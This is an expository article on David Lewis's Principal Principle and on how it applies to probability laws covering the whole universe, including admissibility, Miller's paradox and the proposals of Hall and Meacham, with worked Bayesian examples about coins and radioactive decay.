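# The Principal Principle and Probability Laws over the Whole Universe

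## Credence, chance and two kinds of probability law

The Principal Principle is a rule about how a person's degrees of belief should depend on objective probabilities. Someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and who has no inside information about the toss, should be 50% confident of heads. The philosopher David Lewis named the rule in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). It is now a standard topic in Bayesian epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies how strongly a reasonable person should believe things and how new evidence should change those beliefs. Statisticians also rely on it, usually under the name "direct inference principle", whenever they use a hypothesis about probabilities to decide how strongly to expect a result.

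Lewis's examples were coin tosses and decaying atoms, but physics also contains probability laws that cover the entire history of the universe or the exact state in which it began. The Principal Principle is harder to apply to these laws, and explaining why requires some definitions.

### Belief in degrees

A possible world is a complete way that things could be. Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, takes it to be a spacetime and everything in it. Philosophers in this field treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds at which it is true. "The coin lands heads at noon" is the set of all worlds in which the coin lands heads at noon, and the conjunction of two propositions is the overlap of their sets.

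A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Most Bayesians hold that a reasonable person's credences obey the rules of probability: no credence is negative, the set of all worlds has credence 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each. One argument for this uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. If credences set the prices a person will pay, this person will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person loses $5 whatever happens.

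Conditional credence is credence on a supposition. For propositions A and B, with C for the person's credences,

C(A | B) = C(A and B) / C(B), provided C(B) is above zero.

Conditioning is a rule for learning. When a person learns E and nothing more, their new credence in every proposition should equal their old credence in it given E. To do this, the person lowers their credence in every possibility that conflicts with E to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor so that the total is 1.

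Suppose someone is sure that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, finds the two values equally believable, and then sees the coin land heads once.

| Possibility | Credence before the toss | Credence after seeing heads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance 0.4, lands heads | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Chance 0.4, lands tails | 0.30 | 0 |
| Chance 0.6, lands heads | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Chance 0.6, lands tails | 0.20 | 0 |

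The two surviving possibilities had a total credence of 0.5, so the credence in each doubles. Credence that the coin favours heads goes from 0.5 to 0.6, and credence that the next toss will land heads goes from 0.5 to 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52.

If we reverse updates like this one until we have removed everything a person has ever learned, we are left with an initial credence function, which gives the credences a reasonable person would have before any evidence. Conditioning this function on the person's total evidence gives their present credences. Nobody has ever been in that initial state, but the idealisation is useful because a rule linking chance to present credences would have to allow for what people already know. Someone who watched a fair coin land heads should no longer be 50% confident of heads, and a rule about initial credences doesn't require them to be.

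Lewis called an initial credence function reasonable if conditioning it on any course of experience would give beliefs reasonable for someone who had lived through that experience. He had no test for telling reasonable functions from unreasonable ones, but thought it enough that people do distinguish them. He required a reasonable function to assign zero only to the impossible proposition, because conditioning can never raise a credence from zero, whatever the evidence. Bayesians still disagree about what other constraints a reasonable initial credence function must satisfy.

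### Chance

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, has a half-life of about 4,499 days. An atom has a 50% chance of decaying in that period, so it has about a 5.5% chance of decaying in the next year. This probability is an objective chance. It is a property of the atom and its situation, and it would have the same value even if nobody had ever thought about tritium.

Credence and chance also differ sharply in numerical precision. In *Three Roads to Objective Probability*, Maudlin finds it incredible that any exact number measures his confidence in string theory, and he regards numerical credences as a convenient fiction. Physicists, however, measure half-lives to within parts per ten thousand and expect to do better with more work.

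The chance of heads can differ from the proportion of tosses that land heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that a coin tossed once and then melted down has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. If chance were the same as frequency, every coin tossed an odd number of times would be biased, because exactly half of its tosses cannot land heads. When a fair coin is tossed ten times, it lands heads exactly nine times in about one run in a hundred. Even in a million tosses, a fair coin has less than a one in a thousand chance of landing heads exactly 500,000 times.

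Some philosophers reply that chance is the frequency that would emerge if the tosses went on forever. Lewis answered that countless sequences might emerge, with different frequencies, and each has some chance of coming about, so there is no single sequence that would emerge. Maudlin makes a similar point about actual atoms. The universe contains a finite number of tritium atoms, so there is a calculable chance, tiny but nonzero, that all of them decay well before the half-life.

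Frequencies are still the main evidence about chances. The table above shows how this works, and the evidence gets stronger quickly with more tosses. If the same person saw 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of the 0.6 hypothesis would go from even to about 3,300 to 1.

### Laws about what happens next

Chen distinguishes two ways in which probability enters a physical theory. One is through stochastic dynamics, which assign chances to what a system does next, given its present state. In radioactive decay, for example, a tritium atom has a 5.5% chance of decaying in the coming year, whether it formed this morning or fifty years ago. Another example is the Ghirardi–Rimini–Weber theory, a version of quantum mechanics in which the wave function (the mathematical object that represents a quantum system's state) collapses at random moments, with chances that depend on the wave function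 at the time.

Chances for single steps multiply into chances for longer stretches of history. A tritium atom has about a 94.5% chance of surviving one year and so about an 89% chance of surviving two. The possible futures form a tree with a chance on each branch, and the chances change as branches drop away. Lewis imagined someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and chooses every turn by tossing a coin. The chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42% at the entrance, fall to 26% by 11:30 after some bad turns, and climb to 78% by 11:45.

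Each of these chances depends on an earlier state. As Maudlin notes, a stochastic dynamics therefore implies nothing about how the universe began, because no state came before the first one.

### Laws about the whole history

The other way to bring in probability is to assign it to the initial state of the universe, which most naturally suits deterministic theories. Chen calls a theory deterministic if, whenever two worlds allowed by its laws agree at one time, they agree at all times. Newtonian mechanics is the usual example, though there are some exotic exceptions. The microstate of the universe is the exact position and momentum of every particle. For N particles, it is a list of 6N numbers, or one point in an enormous space of possible states. A complete history is a curve through that space. Under determinism no two curves cross, so each microstate belongs to exactly one history.

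Nobody knows the microstate of anything larger than a few particles. People know only its macrostate, a coarse description such as "a cup of tea at 80°C with an ice cube in it", which fits a vast number of microstates. Almost all of those microstates lead to melted ice, but a tiny fraction lead to a larger ice cube in hotter tea, which the laws of motion permit. When physicists call the second outcome possible but extremely unlikely, they are comparing the sizes of these two sets of microstates.

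Both sets are infinite, so we can't compare their sizes by counting. A measure is a rule that gives sizes to sets, as length does for stretches of a line and volume does for regions of space. If the whole space has size 1, the measure obeys the rules of probability. A common example is a toy universe whose entire state is a number between 0 and 1. At each tick the number doubles, and if the result is 1 or more, the whole-number part drops off. The state counts as "heads" when the number is at least one half, and "tails" otherwise. A universe that starts at 0.3 goes to 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, which gives tails, heads, tails, tails, heads. The starting state determines the whole sequence, so nothing is random. Suppose length is the measure on starting states. The starting states that give heads at the first tick run from 0.5 to 1 and have size one half. Those that give heads at the first two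 ticks run from 0.75 to 1 and have size one quarter. So the probability of a second head given a first is one quarter divided by one half, which is one half, as for a fair coin.

A universe-wide law does the same for the real world by putting a probability measure on possible initial states, or directly on complete histories. Every other probability follows from this measure. The probability of an event is the measure of the set of histories in which it happens, and the probability of one event given another is a ratio of two such measures. Some versions of statistical mechanics, the theory that relates heat to the motion of particles, have a law of this kind, which spreads probability evenly over the microstates compatible with a special, highly ordered beginning. Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic theory that reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics, is another example. Its particles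 always have definite positions, and the wave function steers them. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, describe a particle entering a magnet that deflects it up or down. It goes up if it starts in the top half of its wave packet and down if it starts in the bottom half. The 50% probability of each result comes entirely from the measure over starting positions.

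The line between the two kinds of law is less clean than this suggests. Given a definite starting state, the tree of chances in a stochastic dynamics also defines a probability measure over complete histories. A deterministic theory still differs in that all of its probability is in the initial state, and the universe had only one initial state. A measure also assigns sizes to sets of worlds rather than to individual worlds. Barrett and colleagues point out that in the usual continuous setting every world belongs to some set of measure zero, which makes it hard to say what such a law requires of the actual world.

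Lewis would have rejected the word "chance" here. Maudlin quotes his view that reconciling chance with determinism "can't be done". Many philosophers of physics have since disagreed with him, because the probabilities of statistical mechanics look as objective as those of radioactive decay.

### What makes a claim about chance true

Philosophers disagree about what chance is, and the disagreement matters for almost every problem that follows. Humeans, named after David Hume, hold that the basic facts are particular events across all of space and time, and that the pattern of these events determines all the laws and chances. In Lewis's version, the laws and chances are those in the best system, the description of the pattern that best balances simplicity, strength (how informative it is) and fit (how probable it makes the actual course of events). Non-Humeans hold that laws and chances are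 further facts that the pattern does not determine.

Suppose every tritium atom that ever exists decays within five years. Maudlin, a non-Humean, would say that the half-life might still be 4,499 days, in which case an extremely unlikely run of early decays would have misled that world's physicists. A Humean would say that the half-life in that world is shorter, because no fact about the half-life is independent of what actually happens.

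Non-Humeans object that a summary of events can't explain those events. Loewer, in *David Lewis' Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, raises the Humean objection that if chances are separate from everything that actually happens, it is a mystery why knowing them should guide anyone's expectations about what happens. Humeans can also more easily accommodate a probability for the initial state of the universe, which they treat as one more part of the summary.

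### The principle and the question

One step in the coin table does not follow from the rules of probability. To get 0.20 for "chance 0.4, lands heads", the person multiplied their credence of 0.5 in the hypothesis by 0.4. This assumes that their credence in heads, supposing the chance of heads is 0.4, should also be 0.4. A person with credence 0.9 in heads on that supposition would break no rule of probability. The step relies on the Principal Principle. Informally, a person who is sure of an event's chance should have a credence in the event equal to that chance, unless they have evidence about the event that bypasses the chance, such as a reliable report of how the toss came out.

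Lewis formulated the Principal Principle for a person at a particular moment, when the past is settled and the future is still a matter of chance. A probability law over the whole universe assigns probabilities to entire histories, and a person inside one of those histories has little evidence about which one it is. If such a person were certain that the law is true, what should they believe about everything else?

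## How the Principal Principle sets a credence

Lewis introduced the principle with four questions about a coin. He answered them without argument, hoping readers would find the answers obviously right, and then looked for a rule that would give all four answers.

### Four questions about a coin

Imagine a spectator who is certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads when an umpire tosses it at noon, and who knows nothing else relevant. Lewis holds that this spectator should be 50% confident of heads. Strictly speaking, the 50% chance belongs to the whole arrangement of coin, umpire, air and ground, because all of them affect the toss. Anyone who doubts that coin tosses are matters of chance can substitute the decay of a radioactive atom.

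Now suppose the spectator has also learned that the coin's centre of mass is off to one side, that it landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and that duplicates of it landed heads about 90% of the time over thousands of tosses. The spectator is still certain that the chance of heads at noon is 50%. Lewis says the spectator's credence in heads should still be 50%. The earlier tosses are relevant to the noon toss only as evidence about the chance of heads, so if they haven't changed the spectator's opinion about the chance, they give no reason to change the credence.

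Lewis accepted that it might be unreasonable to stay certain that the coin is fair after seeing all this, but he didn't think that affected the answer. A moral code that forbids robbery can also require people who rob anyway to rob only the rich. Similarly, a particular credence in heads goes with certainty about the chance, even if that certainty is unreasonable.

Lewis called this kind of stability resiliency, a term he took from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. It requires the spectator to be completely certain of the chance. Suppose someone has a credence of one in a million that the chance of heads on every toss is 90%, and the rest of their credence is on 50%. A run with 86 heads in 100 tosses is about 1.5 trillion times as probable if the chance is 90% as it is if the chance is 50%. After seeing that run, this person should favour 90% by more than a million to one.

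Resiliency also has limits. Suppose it is now afternoon and a fairly reliable witness reports that the coin landed heads. The spectator is still just as sure that the chance just before noon was 50%, but should now be nearly certain of heads. Suppose instead the witness reports that the noon toss was one of ten tosses, nine of which landed heads. If the spectator trusts the report and can't tell the ten tosses apart, their credence in heads at noon should be 90%. Lewis called evidence of this kind inadmissible, and evidence like the record of earlier tosses admissible. He didn't define admissibility, but suggested that admissible evidence affects credence in an outcome only through credence about its chance.

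In Lewis's last case the spectator has no inadmissible evidence but is unsure what the chance is, and divides their credence among three possibilities.

| Chance of heads | Credence that this is the chance | Contribution to credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 13.5% |
| 35% | 22% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 51% | 40.8% |

The contributions add up to 62%, so the spectator should be 62% confident of heads. Someone who was certain that the chance was 62% would have the same credence and would pay the same price for a bet on the noon toss. But if both learned of the record of 86 heads in 100, the person who was certain would stay at 62%, while the spectator would move to 80%, because the record would all but rule out the two lower chances.

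### The formula

Lewis's rule for all these cases is

C(A | XE) = x.

Here C is any reasonable initial credence function and A is a proposition, such as "the coin lands heads at noon". X is the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x. E is any proposition that is compatible with X and admissible at t, and XE is the conjunction of X and E.

The E in the formula stands for the person's other evidence. Vranas (2002), in *Have Your Cake and Eat It Too*, imagines a crystal ball that can reveal only chances. If it shows that the stock market has an 80% chance of crashing next week, its owner should be 80% confident of a crash. If the ball malfunctions and also displays the chances of many other events, the owner can ignore the extra output because it is admissible.

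C has to be an initial credence function. A spectator who has watched the coin land heads is certain of heads, and stays certain on the supposition that the chance before the toss was 50%. If we applied the formula to this spectator's current credences, it would require 50% instead. Meacham (2010), in *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle*, shows that the restriction to admissible evidence does not prevent this contradiction, because it applies to E, and the observation of heads is already part of the credence function. Meacham notes that Lewis himself used current credences in a 1994 paper. *Understanding Admissibility* (2013) distinguishes Lewis's rule, which applies to initial credences, from the earlier Miller's principle, which applies to all reasonable credence functions.

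The time t is the time of the chance, which need not be the time of the credence. In Meacham's example, someone learns that a coin tossed in 1900, before they were born, had a 50% chance of landing heads just before the toss. They have no evidence about how it landed, so their credence in heads should be 50%. A rule that matched today's credences to today's chances wouldn't help them, because the toss is in the past and its present chance of heads is either 0 or 1, and they don't know which.

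A can be any proposition that has a chance, including one about many events together. Lewis gives the example of getting exactly seven heads in a particular series of eleven tosses. If the coin is fair, this has a chance of about 16%, so someone certain that the coin is fair should believe it to that degree. The value of x can also be infinitesimal, that is, greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Lewis used this for the chance that a fair spinner stops at one exact point.

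People are rarely certain of a chance, but the formula still constrains them. The credence someone should have in A, given admissible evidence E, is

C(A | E) = the sum, over every possible value x, of x × C(X | E).

The credence is the average of the possible chances, weighted by how strongly the person believes in each. The table for the three-way case shows this sum written out.

### Miller's paradox

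Lewis insisted that x must be a number, not a description that refers to one, such as "the chance of tails". The reason goes back to a paradox that the philosopher David Miller published in 1966.

Under the simple rule, credence in heads, given that the chance of heads is x, should be x. The rule is supposed to hold for every x, so x can be replaced with "the chance of tails". The rule then seems to require that credence in heads, given that the chance of heads equals the chance of tails, equal the chance of tails. But the two chances are equal only if both are 50%, so the rule also requires this credence to be 50%. It follows that the chance of tails is 50%. The argument uses no facts about the coin, so it would work equally well for a weighted coin or any other event.

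Lewis discussed an even shorter version, which replaces x with "the chance of heads". The supposition is then that the chance of heads equals the chance of heads, which is true in every possible world and so adds nothing to what the person believes. This version therefore requires everyone's credence in heads to equal the actual chance of heads, even if they have never had any evidence about it. If the coin is in fact fair, someone with excellent but misleading evidence of bias would still have to be 50% confident of heads.

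Both arguments go wrong when they replace x with a description. "The chance of tails" refers to 0.5 in possible worlds where the coin is fair and to 0.2 in worlds where the coin has an 80% chance of heads. Lewis compared the mistake to concluding that there had to be nine planets, the official count when he wrote, because it is never contingent whether a given number is nine. "The number of planets" is also a description, and it refers to different numbers in different possible worlds.

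The paradox disappears when x is a number. The worlds where the chance of heads equals the chance of tails are exactly the worlds where the chance of heads is 0.5, so the two descriptions pick out the same proposition. For this proposition, x is 0.5, so the principle gives a credence of 0.5. The calculation doesn't use the actual chance of tails, which might be 0.2.

### History and theory

Lewis also gave a second version of the principle, which he found easier to work with:

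C(A | HT) = the chance of A at time t.

H is the complete history of a possible world up to t. T is the complete theory of chance for that world, a set of conditionals that specify what the chances would be at any time, given each possible history up to then. For Lewis's labyrinth, T would include the chance of reaching the centre from each point the walker might have reached at each moment, but not which turns the walker actually takes.

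The original version implies this one if HT is admissible. H and T together settle every chance at t, so if the chance of A at t is x, then X follows from HT, and XHT is the same proposition as HT. Taking HT as the evidence E in the original formula gives C(A | XHT) = x, and so C(A | HT) = x. Lewis argued that HT is admissible. He held that facts about the past are generally admissible, and that facts about how chances depend on history are too.

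The derivation in the other direction divides the possible worlds into cells. Two worlds are in the same cell if they have the same history up to t and the same theory of chance. Within each cell, the history-and-theory version sets credence in A equal to the chance. Suppose someone's admissible evidence, together with X, leaves several cells open. X is true in all of them, so the chance of A is x in each. Credence in A is an average of these chances, so it is also x. This works only because admissible evidence keeps or removes whole cells. Evidence that removed part of a cell, such as all the worlds in it where the coin lands tails, could change the credence to any value. Lewis also noted that the argument can fail when there are infinitely many cells, but he thought the failures too peculiar to matter.

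Meacham shows why the original version needs a provision for admissible evidence. Without one, it constrains only credence given X. Suppose the chance of heads is 50% in just two cells, and a person has the same initial credence in each. Given the first cell they are certain of tails, and given the second they are certain of heads. Their credence in heads, given that the chance is 50%, is then the average of 0 and 1, which is 50%, as the principle requires. But if they learn that the first cell is the actual one, they will know that the chance of heads is 50% and still be certain of tails. To exclude this, the principle has to apply to each cell separately, so H and T must be admissible.

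Vranas points out that the derivations in both directions need the assumption that H and T together are admissible. If they were inadmissible, the history-and-theory version could fail while the original version still worked for ordinary evidence. Lewis later thought they were inadmissible, because of his Humean view of chance. Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025), in *Formal consistency of the principal principle revisited*, set out exactly how a credence function must relate to a set of chance functions to satisfy the principle, including "modest" chance functions, which leave some chance that they are not the true ones.

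Nobody has ever known a complete history or a complete theory of chance, but Meacham argues that the history-and-theory version still affects what ordinary people should believe, because it constrains the initial credences from which their present credences come. Suppose someone's evidence leaves two cells open, and A has a chance of 1/2 in one and 1/3 in the other. If their credences in the cells are 60% and 40%, their credence in A must be 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/3, or about 43%.

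Some consequences of this version are purely about chance. The history up to 11:30 is the history up to 11:00 plus everything that happened in between. So the chance at 11:30 of reaching the centre of the labyrinth must equal the chance at 11:00, conditional on those events. Chances change over time in the same way as the credences of someone who learns by conditioning, with events taking the place of evidence. The chances at any one time, together with the events that follow, therefore determine all later chances.

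The equation also seems to define chance as the credence a reasonable person would have, given H and T. Lewis noticed this but doubted that anyone could explain what a reasonable initial credence function or a complete theory of chance is without mentioning chance. According to *Understanding Admissibility*, he later took the principle to describe the role that something must play to count as chance.

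### Testing theories of chance

Physicists measure chances by counting. Brown and Ben Porath (2020), in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, give the example of carbon-14's half-life. Measurements from 1946 to 1961, which physicists now discard, ranged from about 4,700 to 7,200 years, and a 2012 estimate is 5,700 years, give or take 30. Two methods of measuring the average lifetime of a free neutron give results that differ by four standard deviations, and as of 2020 nobody understood why. Brown and Ben Porath question whether there are objective chances at all, but they accept that some processes produce fairly stable frequencies.

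A count of decays affects credence in a claim about a half-life through Bayes's theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional credence. For a hypothesis G and data D,

C(G | D) = C(D | G) × C(G) / C(D).

The likelihood, C(D | G), is how strongly the person expects the data D, supposing the hypothesis G is true. If G assigns a chance to D, the Principal Principle sets the likelihood equal to that chance.

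For example, suppose a physicist is sure that each atom of a new isotope has either a 10% or a 20% chance of decaying within a day, independently of the others. The physicist has 80% credence in the first hypothesis and 20% in the second. Of ten atoms, three decay in the first day. Three atoms out of ten can be chosen in 120 ways, so the chance of this result is 120 × p³ × (1 − p)⁷, where p is each atom's chance of decaying within the day.

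| Chance of decay for one atom | Credence before | Chance of three decays in ten | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.201 | 0.040 | 0.47 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.086, gives the last column. The data favour the 20% hypothesis by a factor of about 3.5, which almost cancels the physicist's initial preference for the other one. If the physicist then watches 100 fresh atoms and 20 of them decay, this result favours the 20% hypothesis by a factor of about 85 and raises credence in it to about 99%.

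Without the principle, another physicist could start with the same 80% and 20% credences but swap the two likelihoods, treating three decays in ten as more likely if the chance is 10% than if it is 20%. This physicist would still obey the rules of probability, but the first day's result would raise their credence in the 10% hypothesis to 93%. Barrett and Chen (2025) conclude in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle* that without some such principle, there is no principled way to use data to compare rival hypotheses about chance.

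The principle does not settle the credences that the physicists start with. Lewis thought these depended on earlier evidence and on initial credences, which can vary from person to person. But physicists who start from different credences will still agree that the first day's result favours the 20% hypothesis by a factor of 3.5, and with enough data they will usually come to agree on the hypothesis. The spectator who was certain that the coin was fair is an extreme exception, because they had no credence in any rival hypothesis and no number of heads could have changed their mind.

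The principle doesn't determine a likelihood for a hypothesis that assigns no definite chance to the data, such as "the chance of decay is neither 10% nor 20%." The physicist in the example avoided this problem by being sure that hypothesis was false. Lewis made a similar simplification when he treated repeated coin tosses, assuming that credence in the remaining possibilities was negligible.

The agreement about likelihoods also depends on what each physicist knew before the experiment. A long record of earlier decays is admissible, so it doesn't change the likelihoods. But if one physicist had a reliable advance report of the day's count, that physicist's likelihoods would no longer equal the chances.

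## Which evidence the principle allows

A physicist with an advance report of the day's decays and a spectator who hears how a coin landed both have evidence that bears on an outcome directly, rather than through information about its chance. Lewis's principle does not require them to match their credence to the chance. Applying the principle therefore requires a way to tell such evidence from the ordinary kind, but Lewis gave examples instead of a definition.

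### A witness and a crystal ball

Suppose the witness to the noon toss reports tosses correctly 95% of the time and says the coin landed heads. The spectator should now be 95% confident of heads, but a principle with no exceptions would require the spectator to stay at 50%.

The same problem can arise before the toss. In *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* (2005), Meacham imagines a crystal ball that reliably shows the future. Someone who looks into it at 11:00 and sees the noon toss land heads should be nearly certain of heads, even though the chance of heads at 11:00 seems to be 50%.

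Some restriction on evidence therefore looks necessary, but Lewis saw that it could be too strict or too loose. If no evidence were admissible, the principle would be vacuous, because it would never apply to anyone who knew anything besides the chance. Admitting all evidence would make it inconsistent. Suppose a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and let the evidence E be the proposition that it lands heads. By the rules of probability, credence in heads given E is 100%, but the principle would set it at 50%. A useful principle has to admit a great deal of evidence but exclude any that leads to this contradiction.

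### The past and the workings of chance

Lewis thought two kinds of evidence were generally admissible. One is historical evidence. A proposition is admissible at time t if it concerns only what has happened up to t. For the noon toss, this covers the result of every earlier toss, the exact structure of the coin and every draught in the room, however hard these would be to discover. Lewis compared such evidence to a suspect's fingerprints on a trigger, which add nothing to the case once everyone agrees that the suspect fired the gun.

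A sentence's wording does not reliably show whether the proposition it expresses is only about the past. "Fred was mortally wounded at 11:58" is true only if Fred goes on to die of the wound, even though it sounds like a report about 11:58. On Lewis's test, a proposition is about history up to noon if it never differs in truth between two possible worlds that match perfectly up to noon. Fred could die of the wound in one such world and recover in the other, so the proposition that he was mortally wounded is not just about history up to noon.

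If facts about the past are admissible, the past is no longer a matter of chance. If the coin landed heads at noon, that fact is admissible at 1:00, so "the coin landed heads" can be both the proposition A and the evidence E. Credence in heads given heads is 1, and under the principle it equals the chance of heads at 1:00, so that chance is also 1. Ned Hall generalised the argument in 1994, as George Masterton explains in *Understanding Admissibility*. Evidence that is admissible for every proposition is admissible for itself, so it must have a chance of 1 or no chance value at all. Lewis welcomed this result for the past, but it causes a problem for laws of chance that assign themselves a chance below 1, which he and Hall proposed the New Principle to solve.

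Lewis's other kind of admissible evidence concerns how chances depend on history. In his labyrinth example, the proposition that the walker's chance of reaching the centre will have fallen to 26% by 11:30 is inadmissible at 11:00, because it implies some bad luck between 11:00 and 11:30. The conditional proposition that the chance would be 26% if the walker were at a certain point at 11:30 is admissible, because it leaves open where the walker will go.

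Even a conditional can reveal information about a chance outcome. Logicians often treat "if P then Q" as false only when P is true and Q is false. On that reading, "if the walker takes this route up to 11:30, the walker will have a 98% chance of becoming a monkey's uncle" practically denies that the walker will take the route. Lewis therefore required a stronger conditional, about what the chances would be. Its "if" part must give a complete history up to some time, and its "then" part must give a chance at that time. He also held that any logical combination of admissible propositions is admissible.

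Lewis added "as a rule" to his claim about history because of seers and time travellers. If someone had visited tomorrow and written down the result of tomorrow's coin toss, the note would be part of the past but would still reveal the result. Lewis acknowledged that a serious physicist ought to allow for this possibility, but he set the problem aside.

Lewis made two changes after criticism from Michael Thau in 1994. He allowed admissibility to come in degrees, so that evidence which reveals a negligible amount about the future can count as nearly admissible. He also made admissibility relative to a proposition. For example, a report that this afternoon's toss landed heads is inadmissible for that toss but may be admissible for a toss in another city. After these changes, there was still no test for deciding whether an unfamiliar piece of evidence was admissible.

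### Chance as an expert

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), Hall suggested a test that treats chance as an expert. People defer to some experts because they know more facts, such as someone who has seen the results of a race, and to others because they are skilled at judging what the facts imply. In Hall's view, chance deserves the second kind of deference.

Suppose a doctor, going by a patient's age and symptoms, thinks there is a 10% probability that the patient has a certain disease. The patient has since tested positive, but the doctor has not seen the result. The test comes out positive for 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. The patient would be foolish to adopt the doctor's 10% or to ignore the doctor entirely. The sensible course is to use the doctor's probability given the positive test, which is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%.

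The corresponding rule for chance is

C(A | E, and the chances are given by ch) = ch(A | E).

Here ch is a chance function, which gives the chance of every proposition that has one. The rule sets credence in A equal to the chance of A conditional on the person's other evidence, so it doesn't need to exclude any evidence as inadmissible. In the witness case, the chance just before noon of heads followed by a correct report is 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. The chance of tails followed by a mistaken report of heads is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. The chance of heads conditional on a report of heads is therefore 47.5 / (47.5 + 2.5), or 95%.

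The rule also gives the right answer in Lewis's case of a witness who reports that, of ten tosses including the one at noon, nine landed heads. If the coin is fair, the one tail is equally likely to be any of the ten tosses, so the probability that the noon toss landed heads, given the report, is 9/10.

Admissibility can then be calculated. E is admissible for A, according to a given law, if the two are independent under that law, meaning that ch(A | E) = ch(A). Philosophers also say that the chance "screens off" A from E, because someone who knows the chance learns nothing more about A from E. For example, the results of a hundred earlier tosses of a coin known to be fair are admissible evidence about a toss at noon, because the chance of heads at noon is 50% whatever those results were. Under Hall's definition, if someone may not know the law, E is admissible for A only if that person's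 initial credences make it certain that A and E are independent under the chances.

Masterton grants that Hall's definition is precise and that evidence which meets it can never break the principle. He doubts that it captures the concept of admissibility, because it leaves out the idea that admissible evidence informs people about A through A's chance. He also extends the definition to degrees of admissibility, measured by how far E moves the chance of A, and this has an odd consequence. Suppose an infallible seer announces that a coin will land heads and that a die will show five. The announcements move the chances from 1/2 to 1 and from 1/6 to 1, so the one about the die counts as less admissible, although each guarantees its result. This second objection is weaker against Hall, because the measure is Masterton's extension.

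Masterton's own approach defines admissibility by independence in the person's credences. E is admissible for A if, once the person knows the chance of A, learning E would not change their credence in A. This fits Lewis's informal description, but it makes the principle easy to satisfy. Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues (2015), in *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference*, warn that if a person's own credences decide what is admissible, the principle reduces to the rule that credence should equal chance except when it doesn't. Hall's definition is less open to this objection because it uses independence in the chances, but it applies only to evidence that the chance function gives a probability above zero.

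### A principle without the restriction

Meacham's proposal is to remove admissibility from the principle. A chance distribution always depends on some facts, which he calls its grounds. For Lewis, the grounds are a complete history up to a time and a complete theory of chance. If G stands for the grounds and ch_G for the chances that they fix, Meacham's Basic Principle is

C(A | G) = ch_G(A).

With Lewis's choice of grounds, this is the history-and-theory version of the Principal Principle, which applies to people with other evidence by constraining their initial credences. Meacham illustrates this with a world whose only chance events are three tosses of a fair coin. Someone knows the law and everything else about this world except how the tosses land.

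For a person who knows only that a fair coin will be tossed three times, there are eight possible histories, each with a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2. The Basic Principle therefore gives each a credence of 1/8. If the person then learns only that the first toss landed heads, four histories remain. Applying the principle again, with the first result now part of the grounds, gives each a credence of 1/4, and so does conditioning the original credences on that result.

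Other evidence may not match the grounds of any chance distribution in Lewis's sense. For example, an informant might say that at least two of the three tosses land heads. This is a fact about the whole sequence and doesn't correspond to any history up to a time, but we can still condition on it.

| What the person learns | Histories left | Credence in each | Credence that the third toss lands heads |
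|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all eight | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| First toss heads | HHH, HHT, HTH, HTT | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| At least two heads in all | HHH, HHT, HTH, THH | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| First toss heads, and at least two heads in all | HHH, HHT, HTH | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The informant's evidence is what Lewis calls inadmissible for the third toss, so Lewis's original principle does not apply. The Basic Principle has already fixed a credence in every history, so whatever the person learns, they set their credence in the excluded histories to zero and scale up the rest.

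The crystal ball doesn't need a special clause either, a point Meacham credits to Hall. If the ball is infallible, then once it shows heads, the history of the world up to that moment and the ball's infallibility together entail that the coin will land heads. The chance of heads is then already 1, not 50%. If the ball is fallible, and the complete history and theory of chance give heads a 50% chance, then someone who knows all of this and is still certain of heads is being unreasonable. A long run of successful predictions would be a reason to doubt the theory that gives 50%, rather than to keep the theory and bet against it.

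In the same paper, Meacham traces much of the confusion about admissibility to two misreadings of Lewis. One is applying the principle to current credences instead of initial ones. Vranas, for example, argued that every version of the principle needs an admissibility clause, because a person who knows that the chance of A was 50% may also know that A occurred. This problem arises only if the principle is a rule about current credences.

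The other misreading is that people should follow only the chance that holds when they form their belief. This is a natural thought for someone who knows several chances of the same event. Suppose someone learns that at 11:00 a walker had a 42% chance of reaching the centre of the labyrinth, and that at 11:30 the chance was 26%. Their credence should be 26%, whatever the time is now, because the grounds of the later chance include those of the earlier one and more.

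Meacham shows that Lewis's principle does not need to specify the time of the chance either. It can refer to the chance of A being x "at some time" instead of "at t" without losing anything, as long as the definition of admissibility changes to match. Time is only a convenient way to sort evidence, because facts about the past are usually admissible.

This equivalence depends on the fact that any two of Lewis's histories are either incompatible or nested, as the history up to 11:30 is nested inside the history up to 11:00. Meacham gives a simple theory whose grounds lack this feature. Only three worlds are possible, and every set of them is the grounds of a chance distribution that is uniform over the set. Someone whose evidence leaves all three worlds open should have a credence of 1/3 in the first world. But the first world also belongs to two pairs, and it has a chance of 1/2 relative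 to each. Every world is in at least one of these pairs, so the proposition "some true grounds give the first world a chance of 1/2" is true in every world and adds nothing to the person's evidence. A principle stated in terms of propositions about chances would then require a credence of 1/2 as well as 1/3.

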